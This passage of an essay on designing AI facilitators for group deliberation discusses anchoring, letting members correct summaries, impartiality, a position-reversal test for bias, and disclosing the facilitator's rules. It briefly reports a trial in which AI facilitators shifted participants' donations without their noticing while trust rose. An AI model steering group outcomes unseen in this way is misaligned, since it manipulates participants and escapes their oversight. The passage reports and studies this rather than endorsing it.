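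**A facilitator should not restate one proposal alone.** Mirroring only one proposal may turn it into an anchor, a risk Kaner doesn't mention. Kaner's technique for disputes is safer. The facilitator summarises both sides' concerns together, checks each summary with the person it describes and then invites comments. An AI could list every current proposal in random order, or ask about the reasons without restating the proposals.

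**Members can correct the record.** After paraphrasing someone, Kaner's facilitator asks "Did I get it?" and keeps asking until the speaker feels understood. If a member says a summary has missed their point, the facilitator accepts this without arguing. Otherwise, people in subordinate groups may be "heard to say 'yes' when what they have said is 'no'", in the words of Jane Mansbridge, a political theorist whom Fraser quotes.

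DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly*, a guide to running citizens' assemblies, lets members decide the final wording of their recommendations. An edit button may not be enough, because few Habermolt users revised what their agents had written. Asking Eve directly whether the sentence about the bus matches what she meant would be better.

The evidence for these moves varies a good deal.

| Move | Support |
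|---|---|
| Collect views privately first | Mixed. Preparation with a chatbot improved discussions in Li and colleagues' trial, but writing alone had no clear benefit. |
| Vary who opens | Argument and professional experience only. |
| Ask certain speakers for grounds | Indirect. Arguments spread correct answers in the puzzle experiments, but no trial tested this request. |
| Ask quiet or unsure speakers for content | Trials support inviting quiet members, which brought in more facts or evened out participation. They did not test unsure members separately. |
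| Keep hedges and attribution | Indirect. Audits found that models often make claims sound more certain, but did not measure the effect on groups. |
| Avoid restating one proposal alone | Indirect. Facilitators shifted donations in the charity trial, and the transcripts suggest that restatement was the cause. |
| Let members correct the record | Trial support for drafted statements, which members preferred when the system used their critiques. Untested in live discussions. |

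### The charge that correction is partial

The International Association of Facilitators commits its members to impartiality about content and asks them to minimise their influence on outcomes. The conduct described above arguably violates these standards. Ana is the strongest supporter of the closure and Eve its strongest opponent, so asking Ana for grounds and helping Eve to develop her point will probably reduce support for the closure, whatever the facilitator intends.

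One answer is that leaving the discussion alone also has effects. Fraser argues that acting as though inequalities don't exist usually benefits the dominant group, and suggests discussing them openly. Abdullah et al., in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, distinguish equality, which treats everyone the same, from equity, which takes account of people's circumstances. Under equity, a facilitator may give Eve help that Ana doesn't need. These arguments show that doing nothing can be unfair, but they don't establish which correction would be fair.

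Estlund argues that when a real discussion fails to meet one condition of the ideal, sticking to the others can make things worse. He therefore rejects the view, held by some theorists, that real discussions should resemble the ideal one as closely as possible. For example, a duty not to interrupt makes sense while most people observe it, but someone who keeps to it when everyone else is interrupting may never speak. Likewise, if one side uses power to get its way, the other side may be justified in departing from the normal rules to restore some balance, but only in ways that serve the rules' original purpose.

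This supports correction in principle, but it doesn't give an AI facilitator much freedom. Estlund is mainly defending citizens who take disruptive action in wider politics, and accepts that formal meetings should keep closer to the ideal. The argument also depends on power having entered the discussion. Ana wrote 40 per cent of the words and never hedged, but that could be because she has power or because she has read the accident reports. The facilitator usually can't tell which, so it should choose corrections that do little harm if she is right. It should therefore ask for her reasons, which will strengthen her case if they are good, rather than discount her view because she sounds sure.

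Estlund recalls Alexander Meiklejohn's defence of the rules of New England town meetings, which forbid people to talk out of turn or stray far from the topic. These rules limit how people speak but leave them free to express any view. A facilitator's corrections can be impartial in this sense even if they help one side in a particular discussion, as long as they would help the other side if the positions were reversed.

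A researcher can test whether a facilitator treats both sides of an issue alike by reversing the dominant member's position. Suppose that member supports a proposed closure in 100 test transcripts and opposes it in another 100 that are otherwise as similar as possible. If the facilitator asks the member for reasons in 60 of the first set and 58 of the second, it is treating the two sides alike. If it asks in 60 and 35, it is harder on supporters of the closure. The researcher should also compare invitations to speak and summaries, because a facilitator could question both sides equally and still favour one in what it repeats.

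Even a facilitator that passes this test favors some ways of speaking over others, because it makes discussions less rewarding for people who prefer to assert things and move on. This is a choice about how the group should talk, so the group should know about it.

### Telling participants the rule

The International Association of Facilitators' code requires facilitators to seek a group's "conscious agreement to the process", which people can't give to a rule they don't know about. Disclosure also makes Ana less likely to take a request for grounds as an accusation, since she knows that everyone will get one, and makes Eve less likely to feel singled out by an invitation.

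Participants' trust can't replace disclosure. In the charity trial, participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators shifted participants' donations. They couldn't notice the shift because each group saw only its own discussions.

In the road discussion, the facilitator could begin by posting: "I'll ask each of you privately for your view and reasons, and I'll randomly choose who starts. I'll ask for the source of any claim that could change the decision, whoever makes it. You can pass on any question and correct anything I write about you." It should also say who can read the private answers. If it has relevant facts, such as the bus timetable, the association's code suggests that it may offer them when the group needs and doesn't have them, but should first explain that it is changing roles.

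Deciding who should choose the rule is harder. DemocracyNext has assembly members agree on their own working rules at the start, which also gives them practice in deciding together before they reach the main issue. But a confident member may dominate that decision too. The philosopher Fabienne Peter argues that making political equality a condition of democratic legitimacy leads to a dilemma, and a meeting's organiser faces a similar one. Imposing a rule of equality takes a decision away from the group, but letting the group choose may allow existing inequalities to shape the rule.

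A reasonable compromise is for the organiser to propose a default and let members object or suggest changes privately before the discussion starts. A private vote at the end is also a good idea. DemocracyNext says members can vote on recommendations by raising their hands, which is quick but lets everyone see who disagrees with Ana.

Disclosing the rule could encourage members to game it. If they learn that hedged remarks get friendly follow-up questions, some may start adding "maybe" to everything. This is another reason to base the rule on whether a claim matters and who has had a chance to speak, rather than on how confident members sound. The rule should also be simple enough for members to see how it works, like the queue on Stanford's platform.

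Announcing a principle does little unless the facilitator also acts on it. In Alsobay and colleagues' trial, an opening message alone didn't improve decisions. After the meeting, the facilitator could therefore give members a short record of whom it invited to speak, whom it asked for grounds and whose proposals it repeated. If the record showed that the facilitator had asked Ana for grounds five times and never asked Ben, Ana could cite this in a complaint and the organiser would know what to fix.
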